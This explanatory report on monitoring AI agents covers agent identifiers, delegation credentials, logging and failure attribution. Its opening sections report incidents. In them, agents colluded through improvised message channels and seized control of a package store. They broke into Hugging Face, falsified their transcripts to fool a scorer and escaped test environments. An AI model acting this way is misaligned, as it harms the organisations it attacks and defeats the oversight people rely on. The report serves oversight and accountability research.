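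GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the unreleased research model powered the rest. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they could not rule out that it had. It may also have shared the blind spots of the agents it was checking. Even so, the investigators say the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

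Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents expected a scorer to read the record of their work, so they developed ways to falsify it. Their written reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scorer, not human readers. All the cases the researchers noticed were small, obvious experiments, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries that outside investigators found, because the transcripts they read came from OpenAI. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one it shared. Until OpenAI explains the discrepancy, its assurance deserves less weight than the investigators' finding.

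The investigation was also narrower than an audit. OpenAI set the period under review and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was removed except where they noted it, and they took no payment. But they did not examine the earlier events in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how the company responded. The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. It is fairly credible because the company had little to gain from admitting them, but outsiders cannot tell whether the list is complete. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents.

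### Other incidents and one watched trial

Less is publicly known about other incidents from 2026, but several involved long delays. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during evaluations dating back to April. An incident during a May test of Google's Gemini was confirmed only in September. The shortest delay was the two hours in the data exposure at Meta in March.

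The table separates the stages of the Hugging Face case because different people noticed different parts of it. A dash marks a point that the known dates and accounts do not establish.

| Event | First observer | Delay | Revealing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training start leaving each other messages, 12 May | A team at OpenAI, around 26 May | About two weeks | An agent's activity on the message board |
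| Agents take administrator control of OpenAI's package store, 26 June | OpenAI's responders, 5 July | Nine days | An outage alarm, then the store's settings and accounts |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About two days | Security signals sorted by a language model |
| The same attack, traced to OpenAI's agents | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help, 20 July | Nine days | Stolen credentials that appeared in both companies' investigations |
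| An OpenAI agent opens Medicare files, 18 June | OpenAI, in August | Six to eleven weeks | – |
| Anthropic's models enter outside systems, from April | – | Three to four months until disclosure, for the earliest case | – |
| Incident in a Gemini test, May | – | Three to five months until confirmation | – |
| Meta's internal agent exposes data, March | – | Two hours | – |

The delays have different end points. For Anthropic and Gemini, they run until the public could know, and the developers may have noticed much earlier. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the files for at least ten days before it told the affected government. Faster detection would not have shortened that part of the delay, which depends on when a company chooses to report or is legally required to.

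The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, instead watched agents throughout a trial. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Because the institute also knew how many runs had none, it could calculate a rate, which a collection of incidents cannot provide. The sample was small, so if the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere between about 5% and 14%. It would be a mistake to apply this rate to agents with other tasks or tools.

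### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these cases arose in testing or training, where developers often deliberately remove safeguards and may set impossible tasks. OpenAI found in early experiments that adding the software and instructions from its public products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

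The incidents are better evidence about monitoring. OpenAI controlled the computers, held the transcripts and employed specialists in both security and model behaviour. Few deployers of agents have all these advantages. But OpenAI had left these research runs without some of the checks it applies to its products, so a smaller company that uses those checks might notice a similar problem sooner.

The Hugging Face case only partly supports the idea that companies should collect more data. OpenAI already had the records it needed and three warnings before the attack, but it lacked a system that read the records in time and a clear rule about when to stop. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but could not tell whose agents were responsible, and better logs of its own systems might not have identified them. A reliable mark of origin on the agents' requests would have, though agents trying to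 escape their sandbox might have removed it.

Nobody can count the incidents that remain undetected. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. That figure is a minimum, and it depends on how hard people look and how much companies disclose. The known cases are also likely to be unusually visible. The agents at OpenAI overloaded a shared service and attacked a company with good security systems. A few agents that only read files might have gone unnoticed.

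Old records can reveal some of the missed cases. After the attack, OpenAI used automated tools to search the reasoning from millions of past training and test runs. It found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels to communicate during training, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased sharply over one training run. OpenAI could discover this months later because it had kept the transcripts. Without such records, a similar pattern might never be noticed.

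## Identifying agents and recording who created them

Agent identifiers could have helped Hugging Face find out whose agents had attacked it. An identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs or requests that shows an agent is involved, or which one. It does not by itself show who started the agent or authorized it to act. For that, someone has to record the delegation chain, the sequence of grants of authority from a principal through an agent to its sub-agents.

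### Three choices in designing an identifier

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) sets out three choices about agent identifiers: which outputs carry the identifier, who can read it, and whether it points to a particular agent.

The first choice is partly technical, because an identifier takes a different form in each kind of output. An image could carry a watermark, though a determined user may be able to remove it. A request to an online service could include the identifier as a line in its header, the part that describes the sender. A deployer could mark only significant outputs, such as purchases or requests for large amounts of computing power. In the pump example, the software firm might mark the freight booking and the messages to suppliers, but not the web searches.

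When an agent makes a payment, the bank, the other party and the company that runs the bank's interface might all have reasons to read its identifier. Other agents may need to read it too, because some risks arise only when agents interact. But each additional reader learns something about the user. A supplier that could link several enquiries about pumps to the same manufacturer might guess how badly the manufacturer needed them.

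The least specific identifier shows only that some agent was involved, which is enough to warn people that they are not dealing with a human or to count how often agents use a service. This kind of identifier would not have helped Hugging Face, which already knew that agents were responsible. An identifier for a particular agent lets an investigator trace an action to that agent, its user and its deployer. Chan and colleagues note that proving where such an agent came from may require cryptography.

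In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose identifying agents by instance, which is roughly one user's continuous session with a system. Two instances of the same product can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. Existing identifiers do not distinguish between instances. A user account covers everything that one user's agents do. An access code for an online service usually identifies a user or a device, and only to that service. An agent can include its product's name in a request, but an impostor can use the same name.

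### The agent card

An identifier can lead to further information, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card in *Visibility into AI Agents*. The card covers the underlying system, the particular instance, and the people and companies involved:

| Subject | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Underlying system | Test results, previous incidents, other models or components it depends on |
| Instance | Whether a user or another agent created it; its goal, tools, permissions and lifetime; how easily people can oversee it |
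| People and companies | The user, developers, compute provider and tool providers; people with whom the agent has interacted |

For sub-agents, the most important entry is how the instance was created. The negotiator's card would name the purchasing agent as its creator. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) suggests also recording which other systems an instance has created or is running. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to run an influence campaign, and the agent creates many others that each target one person. A victim's complaint would lead investigators to only one of these agents. Its card would identify the original agent, whose card would list the rest.

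Some entries would be hard to complete or risky to share. The card could include both the goal the user set and the goal the agent appears to be pursuing, but somebody would have to judge the second from the agent's behaviour. A list of everyone an agent had dealt with would be sensitive. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that the card should give more detail for riskier activities. Different readers could also see different parts of the card. For instance, only a government authority could see the user's name.

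The term "agent card" has another meaning in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents that Google introduced in 2025 and later transferred to the Linux Foundation. An A2A agent card is a file that an operator publishes so that other agents can find and use its agent. It lists the agent's name, provider, web address, skills and accepted login methods. The logistics company could publish one for its freight agent, and the negotiator would read it before asking for a quote.

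An A2A card is therefore closer to an entry in a business directory. It describes a service that many customers may use, but it does not identify the instance handling the pump order, who started that instance or who it is working for. A company could publish A2A cards for all its agents without making their actions any easier to trace.

### Trusting an identifier

A supplier that receives an ID also has to know that it is genuine. *IDs for AI Systems* describes three ways to deceive the supplier. An attacker could alter the ID in transit, forge one in the name of a reputable company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and a digital signature exposes a forgery. To prevent a genuine ID from being copied to another agent, the deployer has to bind it to the original agent's outputs. C2PA, a standard for recording the origin of images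 and other content, already does something similar.

None of these methods shows that the information is true. A signature on a card that contains false test results is still valid. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes certification as a partial remedy. A certifier would check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or what data it collects, and could withdraw the certificate later. The supplier would then have to trust the certifier.

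*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also covers identity binding, which connects an agent with a person or company that the law recognises. This involves verifying that party's identity and then linking it to the agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to car licence plates, which can be traced to a driver through a registry. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action, for example. An agent could be linked to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the managers who review its work and an insurer that covers its mistakes.

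### Passing authority down the chain

A supplier that knows whose agent it is dealing with still does not know what the agent is allowed to agree to. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. A delegation credential records that authority in a form that a service can check.

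Many websites already use a suitable standard, OAuth, which lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. The app receives a token, a piece of data that gives it specific permissions for a limited time. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth to agents. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records that the user has authorised the agent to act within certain limits. A service can then distinguish the purchasing agent from the employee and check that the employee authorised it.

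When the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent needs its own credential. It can get one through OAuth token exchange, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The request goes to an authorisation server, which issues credentials. The request contains a token representing the principal and can include another identifying the sub-agent. The server checks the tokens, applies the organisation's rules and issues a new token, which can have narrower permissions.

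For the pump order, the manufacturer's server might issue these credentials, with invented limits:

| Holder | Who delegates the work | What the credential allows | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | The employee | Buy 400 pumps and arrange transport, for up to $60,000 | Five days |
| Negotiator | The purchasing agent | Agree terms with approved suppliers within the $60,000; spend up to $3,000 of it on transport | Two days |
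| Freight agent | The negotiator | Book one delivery to the factory, for up to $3,000 | Four hours |

The freight agent sends its token to a haulier's booking system. In simplified form, the part of the token that records the chain would look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "manufacturer",
  "act": {
    "sub": "freight-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "negotiator",
      "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
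    }
  }
}
```

The first line names the principal. Each "act" entry, short for "actor", names an agent. The entries start with the agent now using the token and work back to the one the employee instructed. The booking system checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time and whether the booking is within the limits. It should also make the freight agent prove that it holds a secret key linked to the token, because otherwise anyone who copied the token could use it.

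The haulier also has to accept the manufacturer's server as an issuer of tokens. This is easy to arrange inside one company, and members of a freight exchange could agree on it in advance. If the negotiator found the freight agent on the open web, the haulier may never have heard of the manufacturer and so have no reason to trust its tokens.

The chain is more useful to an investigator than to the haulier's booking system. Under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to grant access must consider only the token's main contents and the current actor; the earlier agents are listed for information. The standard also does not guarantee that permissions narrow at each step, which depends on the server's rules. A careless configuration could give the freight agent authority to spend the full $60,000.

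Limits on individual credentials do not necessarily limit total spending either. If the purchasing agent started three negotiators, each with a credential limited to $60,000, together they could spend $180,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to divide the budget between them or deduct every purchase from a shared balance.

Token exchange also reveals to the server each sub-agent that requests its own credential, including the freight agent, which runs outside the software firm's system. With some other kinds of credential, such as macaroons, the holder can add restrictions and pass the credential on without contacting the issuer. This is quicker and still limits the sub-agent's authority, but the issuer may not find out that the sub-agent exists.

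### When a limit changes partway through

A credential that was correct when issued can become wrong during a long task. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days, during which the person responsible realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access management system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is then the marketplace's dispute process.

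If the price was $16,000, the seller would have seen a real agent with a genuine principal and a price within the limit the agent originally received. A complete delegation chain would have helped explain the mistake afterwards but would not have prevented it.

Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent seek confirmation before committing to the deal, and suggest that the marketplace could allow a cooling-off period. Short-lived credentials would also help. If the agent had to renew its token every hour, it would have received the $10,000 limit within an hour of the correction. It could still overspend in the meantime, so a large purchase needs to be checked against the company's current records at the moment of commitment, because the old token would still show $20,000.

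Sub-agents complicate the correction. If the manufacturer in the pump example reduced the purchasing agent's limit, the negotiator would still hold a token with the old limit. The server would have to cancel every token derived from the original, and services would have to check with the server whether a token was still valid. Reid and colleagues say that changing permissions during a task must interrupt the agents in the chain.

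### How sub-agents drop out of sight

An organisation can easily lose track of a sub-agent that uses its parent's credential. If the purchasing agent gave its own token to the three sub-agents it started, all four agents' requests to a supplier's website would appear to come from one agent. A similar problem arises when an agent serves several people and nobody records whose task it is doing. Reid and colleagues think existing technology can fix these problems. They recommend giving every agent its own identity in the organisation's access management system, rather than letting it use an employee's login, and naming a person who is accountable for it.

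Monitoring can also miss sub-agents because nobody registers them. A registry lists agents, usually with their identifiers and owners, but includes only those that someone has added. An organisation can make omissions less likely by issuing credentials only to registered agents. An unregistered sub-agent could then do little that required a login, unless it used its parent's credentials. It could still read public websites or exchange messages through a shared file.

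A registry also misses delegation between existing agents, as in the Hugging Face attack, because these agents need no new credentials to accept work from each other.

Registries open to the public are instead meant to help agents find each other. Agents in the AI Village experiment have added themselves to several. Project NANDA, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is developing a network of registries that would also record each agent's reputation, including its accuracy and number of incidents. But these ratings come from other agents, so one party could register many identities and have them rate each other highly, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

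The number of agents on a platform can be a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals, or one for every 88 agents. Running many agents isn't necessarily deceptive, but if a registry doesn't connect agents with their principals, nobody can use it to tell whether the opinions of 88 agents are independent or all come from one person.

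### Stopping every sub-agent

The number of agents can grow quickly when sub-agents start sub-agents of their own. If one agent starts five sub-agents, each of those starts five, and each of those starts five more, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents.

Reid and colleagues recommend a method they call recursive shutdown, in which each agent passes a stop signal to its sub-agents. If every agent does so, the signal reaches all 156. But if one of the first five sub-agents fails to receive it, that agent and the 30 below it keep running. If each signal had an independent 99% chance of getting through, there would be only about a 21% chance of stopping every agent, and on average about four would keep running.

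A platform that kept its own list of all 156 agents could signal each one directly. A lost signal would then leave only one agent running, and the platform could see which one had not responded and signal it again. This works only for agents on the platform, so the software firm could not use it to stop the freight agent.

Time limits are a backstop, but they have to account for the whole chain. Suppose each agent may run for an hour and starts its sub-agents just before its time is up. The last of the 156 would finish nearly four hours after the first started. If sub-agents inherited their parent's deadline instead of starting a new hour, all of them would stop within the first hour.

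Reid and colleagues also suggest population caps, which limit how many sub-agents can run at once, and limits on sub-agents' requests and use of resources. The cap has to apply to the whole platform or job, because a rule that no agent may start more than five sub-agents would still permit all 156. A ceiling of 20 agents for the job would stop the growth at the second level. A cap doesn't help find agents that keep running after their parent has stopped, but it limits how much they can do. It would not contain an agent that copied itself to computers elsewhere, a risk that Reid and colleagues place at the edge of what a deployer can control.

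Stopping an agent is also different from withdrawing its authority. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) points out that different parties can hold these powers. In the pump example, the manufacturer can withdraw the freight agent's authority to book on its behalf, but only the logistics company can shut the agent down. If the software firm only stops the negotiator, the freight agent's token remains valid for up to four hours, and the agent could still book a lorry for the cancelled order. To cancel the order safely, someone has to stop the agents and revoke their credentials.

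### Standards and adoption in late 2026

Much of the technology for identifying agents already exists, but companies have not agreed on how to use it across organisations. The tools for use within a single company are fairly well developed. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities in a company's directory, much as employees have theirs, and Amazon sells a comparable service. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a concept paper about applying existing identity standards to agents, and began a broader initiative on standards for agents.

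An IETF working group is developing Web Bot Auth to identify agents that visit websites. An agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key the operator published. OpenAI already signs requests from its ChatGPT agent in a similar way. The signature shows which company runs the agent, but not necessarily which instance sent the request or for whom.

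Payment companies have moved further. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, with some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cards. It lets the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched comparable systems around the same time. Card networks are well placed to identify agents because banks and shops already follow their rules.

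Agents in open environments have no such network. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues reported that the technical standards for decentralised credentials were mature, but that agents had no widely trusted credential issuer. They compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a website's address, so a similar service for agents might show which website an agent belonged to without showing who was accountable for it.

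Cancelling credentials is another unsolved problem in open environments. Without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to announce that it has been cancelled. Current systems rely on credentials that expire quickly, which suits a sub-agent with a ten-minute task better than an agent that runs for months. Reid and colleagues also warn, citing South and colleagues' *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, that customers could become locked in to one vendor's identity system. No institution is clearly responsible for making different identity systems work together.

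Adoption is slow partly because identifiers have little value until others recognise them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues contrast identifiers with tools for undoing an agent's mistakes, which help a company even if nobody else has them. A deployer that gives its agents IDs before suppliers can read them bears the cost but gets little benefit. Payments may have been an early use of identifiers because shops and banks both lose money when they cannot tell who authorised a purchase.

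### What an identifier does not show

An identifier can show who acted, but not whether the action was proper. If a malicious web page hijacked the negotiator, the negotiator would still have its genuine ID and valid credentials. A supplier would see nothing wrong with an order the attacker dictated, as long as it was within the negotiator's limits.

Instructions can also change as they pass down a chain, even when no one attacks it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any request that does not break a clear rule, so each may pass on a misunderstanding without questioning it. Suppose the employee asks for the pumps "soon". The purchasing agent tells the negotiator that speed matters most, and the freight agent books an overnight delivery for $2,900. The booking is within the $3,000 limit and every credential is valid, but the employee would have been happy to wait a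 week. Tomašev and colleagues suggest designing agents to recognise ambiguous requests and ask for clarification, even when they have permission to proceed.

Identifiers also do little against agents that pose as humans. An agent that controls an ordinary web browser through an employee's account may look just like the employee, and someone running a scam has good reason to leave the identifier off. A website therefore cannot assume that a visitor without an identifier is a person. It could refuse or slow down such visitors, but this would also affect people and harmless agents whose operators had not adopted the standard.

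## Logs and reconstructing what happened

When an agent places a wrong order, an identifier can show whose agent it was. To find out why it happened, an investigator needs the agent's activity log, which is the stored record of its inputs, outputs and actions. If sub-agents did part of the work, the investigator also needs their logs and a way to put all the entries in sequence.

For example, the manufacturer that asked for 400 pumps and received 800 could trace the mistake only if the systems involved had recorded enough at the time.

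### What the log has to contain

Reid and colleagues recommend logging each agent's actions, its handoffs to other agents, changes of state, intermediate outputs and the context in which it acted. Each entry should name the particular instance of an agent. For the pump order, a useful log would hold at least the following:

| What to record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Instructions and other inputs that each agent received | Did the purchasing agent receive "400" or "800"? |
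| Tool calls, with their inputs, results and status | What did the negotiator order, and did the supplier accept? |
| Handoffs between agents | Did the quantity change when one agent passed on the task? |
| Changes to shared files and memory, with their author and source | Where did the negotiator's figure come from? |
| The authority in force at each important action | Could the negotiator still spend that much? |
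| The parent of each sub-agent | Which agent started the negotiator? |
| The model, prompts and tools in use | Would the same system make the mistake again? |

Logs often leave out the inputs agents received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 failures from an earlier collection that recorded only agents' outputs. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably tell which agent or step was at fault. For their own collection, they placed software between the agents and the model to copy every request and response. This records what the model received without changing the agents or relying on them to report their own actions. The false entries in the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack show why it is better if agents cannot write to their own logs.

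The log also has to record what the agent was authorized to do when it acted. In the earlier example of a company that cut its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000, a record of the $16,000 purchase alone would not explain the mistake. An investigator would also need to see which limit the agent was using and when it had last checked the limit.

### Joining the entries

A trace joins log entries from different agents so that someone can follow one task through all of them. Many software companies produce traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. Each recorded operation has its own identifier, the identifier of the operation that led to it, and a trace identifier that it shares with the other operations in the task. When one agent calls another, it passes on the trace identifier and the identifier of its current operation, and the receiving system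 copies both into its own entries.

Here is a simplified trace of the pump order. All eight entries would have the same trace identifier.

| Entry | Parent | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Purchasing agent | Received the instruction to buy 400 pumps; limit $60,000 |
| 2 | 1 | Search agent | Started; found a supplier that sells pumps in pairs |
| 3 | 2 | Search agent | Wrote "400, sold in pairs" in the shared order file |
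| 4 | 1 | Negotiator | Started; limit $60,000 |
| 5 | 4 | Negotiator | Read the shared order file |
| 6 | 4 | Negotiator | Ordered 400 pairs for $56,000 |
| 7 | 4 | Negotiator | Asked the freight agent to arrange delivery, for up to $3,000 |
| 8 | 7 | Freight agent | Booked a lorry for $2,400 |

The employee and the supplier did nothing wrong. The search agent wrote an ambiguous note, and the negotiator took it to mean 400 pairs. An investigator who started with the order and followed only the parent identifiers would go from entry 6 to entry 4 and then to entry 1, without reaching the note. The two agents were connected only through the file, since the search agent did not start the negotiator and they never exchanged a message.

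Entry 5 therefore needs an additional link to entry 3. OpenTelemetry allows links between operations that are not parent and child, but the agents' software has to keep track of who wrote the version of the file that the negotiator read. Entry 8 comes from the logistics company's system, so it will be missing unless that company copies the trace identifier and shares its record.

Log entries in a standard format may still lack the information needed to reconstruct what happened. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 artificial traces with a fault much like the one in the pump order. One component picks a valid reference to the wrong record, later components follow it correctly, and the mistake appears only at the end. Given every field, five language models found the step where the fault began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. Given only the fields that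 translate directly into OpenTelemetry's general ones, the models could still tell almost perfectly that something had failed, but they found the origin in at most 0.5% of cases.

The reduced traces left out the content of decisions, such as which record the component had chosen. When Zhu and Pu removed only that content from full traces, no model found the origin of any fault. This is partly due to the study's design, because the faulty traces come in pairs that become identical once the decisions are hidden. Zhu and Pu also chose a conservative set of fields, and a company could record more within the same standard. Even so, a log of which agents ran, in what order and whether they succeeded would probably not explain the 800 pumps.

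### A file mistaken for evidence

Belief in an invented contact list spread similarly in the AI Village experiment. A log of messages would have shown OpenAI's o3 asking Claude Sonnet to look up the list, but not why the other agents believed in it. Their evidence was Sonnet's empty file, "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", and an agent could pick up the mistake from that file without receiving any message.

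The agents also had persistent memory, so the belief carried over between sessions. Reid and colleagues report that Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list by searching its mailbox. After that, deleting the empty file might not have been enough. Someone would also have had to find out which agents had stored the claim in memory, which requires a log of memory changes.

Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. The label on this file would have shown that Sonnet made it after o3's request and that it had no source. Agents could then give more weight to verified files than to ones another agent had generated. Using models from different companies is a weaker safeguard, since the agents in AI Village already came from several companies and the mistake spread anyway.

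A label might not have stopped the search either, because the agents carried on even when people corrected them. But it would have helped the people watching, who could have traced the belief to one empty file instead of arguing with four agents.

### Three ways attribution can fail

Reid and colleagues describe three reasons investigators may be unable to establish which agent caused an outcome. The record may be incomplete or split into pieces that nobody can join. It may be complete but too complicated for anyone to find the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

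Most research on the subject uses the definition of a decisive mistake from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later steps follow from that action, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Under this definition, the search agent's note caused the wrong pump order.

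Chen and colleagues use a different rule. If a later agent is responsible for catching a mistake, they treat the mistake as recoverable until that agent misses it. If the agent that checks contracts was also supposed to compare the order with the employee's instruction, they would attribute the failure to that agent, even though the log is the same. Neither rule is wrong, but a developer who wants to write clearer notes might prefer the first, while a company deciding whether its checks work would prefer the second.

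Both rules work poorly when several reasonable choices add up to a harm. Suppose the search agent, the contract checker and the negotiator each accept a two-day delay to save money, delaying the pumps by six days in total. If the factory can cope with a five-day delay, avoiding any one of the three delays would have prevented the harm. All three choices are therefore decisive under Zhang and colleagues' definition, and the search agent gets the blame only because it acted first. If the factory can cope with only a three-day delay, avoiding one delay would not have prevented the harm, so no choice is decisive.

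Researchers increasingly recognise the problem with blaming an agent's failure on a single step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies arguing that doing so often makes no sense. *RecordRoute* (2026) lists newer work, including a benchmark for ambiguous cases and a method that returns a range of suspect steps.

### How well automated attribution works

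Reid and colleagues think better record-keeping would fix the first two failures. Experiments on automated attribution only partly support this, because language models often fail to find the decisive step even in a complete record.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the problem in 2025 with Who&When, a dataset of logs from 184 failed tasks, mostly questions that required web searches or work with files. Of these logs, 126 come from systems that an algorithm assembled, each for one task, and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed, and have up to 130 steps. Three specialists identified the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step in each log. They had to judge what a correction would have changed, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

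The researchers then had GPT-4o search the logs for the mistake in three ways: reading everything at once, reading one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once worked best for finding the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the step where it happened, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

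Newer models do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported a new record on the algorithm-generated logs among methods that weren't given the correct answer to the task. Its method represents how steps influence each other.

| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Magentic-One logs: agent | Magentic-One logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
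| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Step by step, Claude Opus 5 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Influence graphs, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Much of the improvement comes from the better model. On the Magentic-One logs, influence graphs found the right step in 17 cases and the simple method in 15, a difference too small to mean much. Another method, CHIEF, identified the right agent more often on these logs, 72.4% of the time.

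Counting near misses can make scores look better. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a step-by-step method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When logs, but came within three steps in about 60%. The 60% figure is less useful than it sounds because most of the logs have ten steps or fewer. A guess near the middle of a ten-step log is within three steps of seven of the ten. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues left out the short logs when they measured near misses.

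More complete logs also help. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with full inputs and details of how each system was built. Their main method found the decisive step in 30% of them, compared with 17% when given only outputs. When the method could also rerun the system from a suspect step to check the result, accuracy rose to 33%, which still left about two-thirds of the decisive steps unfound. In these tests, the method was given the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have.

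A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, has more certain labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers made its 12,326 failures by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed, so the cause of each failure is known. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution as nearly saturated on the single-agent runs and leaves them out of its tests.

Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help a model predict the label. On another dataset, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time did better than GPT-4.1 on inserted errors and worse on natural ones, and matched it overall. Scores can also mislead if mistakes usually come early in a log, because a program can do well by always guessing an early step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore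 measures how much a method improves on guessing by position.

These tools are accurate enough to help a developer decide where to look, but not to determine who should be liable for a harm. They are also more reliable across many failures than in any single one. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three methods, and all three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure, even though they were usually wrong about the decisive step. When a model is used to diagnose a single failure, its output needs to indicate when the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu tested five models on traces that fitted two different origins equally well. Even with instructions to check the evidence first, two of the models gave a single origin every time.

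### Records that cross organisations

An investigator has to join the software firm's log with the logistics company's to follow the pump order past the negotiator. Reid and colleagues recommend using shared identifiers and having each organisation in a shared environment cryptographically sign the record of what its own agents did.

They also recommend a shared log that reveals tampering. In a common design, each entry has a hash, a short value computed from its contents, and those contents include the previous entry's hash. If the logistics company later altered its booking, the booking's hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. The company could recalculate all the later hashes, but anyone who had kept a copy of the latest one would notice. The shared log can consist only of hashes, so each company can keep its full records private until an investigation.

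Reid and colleagues write that a signature shows only that the participant committed to the record's accuracy. It does not prove that the action happened, that the agent had authority to act, or that the agent understood the request. The logistics company could sign a false entry or omit one, and a shared log would preserve the false entry. If an agent falsified its record before the company signed it, the signature would still be valid.

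Comparing both sides' logs of a handoff can expose some false entries. If the negotiator's log contains a request to move 800 pumps and the freight agent's log contains a request for 400, at least one is wrong. A request that appears in only one log suggests a gap. But this comparison does not help when an action happens inside one company and has no second record, or when both companies have a reason to hide the same thing.

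Companies may not want to share detailed logs. The logistics company might subcontract the delivery to a haulier and prefer not to reveal which one. The manufacturer has no contract with the haulier and may have no right to inspect its records. Tomašev and colleagues propose what they call transitive accountability via attestation, in which each party checks the one it hired and signs a report on the result.

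In this case, the logistics company would monitor the haulier, sign a statement such as "delivery completed on time, cost $1,900", and pass it to the software firm, which would include it in its own report to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would check the signatures rather than monitor the haulier itself. It would rely on the logistics company's ability to monitor its subcontractor, which an independent certifier could have examined. Responsibility would follow the same route, with the manufacturer seeking compensation from the software firm, the software firm from the logistics company, and the logistics company from the haulier.

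This arrangement protects business secrets and works even if the companies use different monitoring systems. But the logistics company is reporting on work it is responsible for, so it has an incentive to make the haulier look good. A summary also leaves out the detail needed to find a decisive step. Attestations are therefore better for showing which company should answer for a failure than for explaining how it happened.

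Tomašev and colleagues add a safeguard for long chains, the "liability firebreak." At certain points, an agent must either accept full responsibility for what its sub-agents do or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. The manufacturer would then have one party to hold responsible even if the records further down were missing. An agent cannot pay compensation, so in practice its deployer would have to accept the liability.

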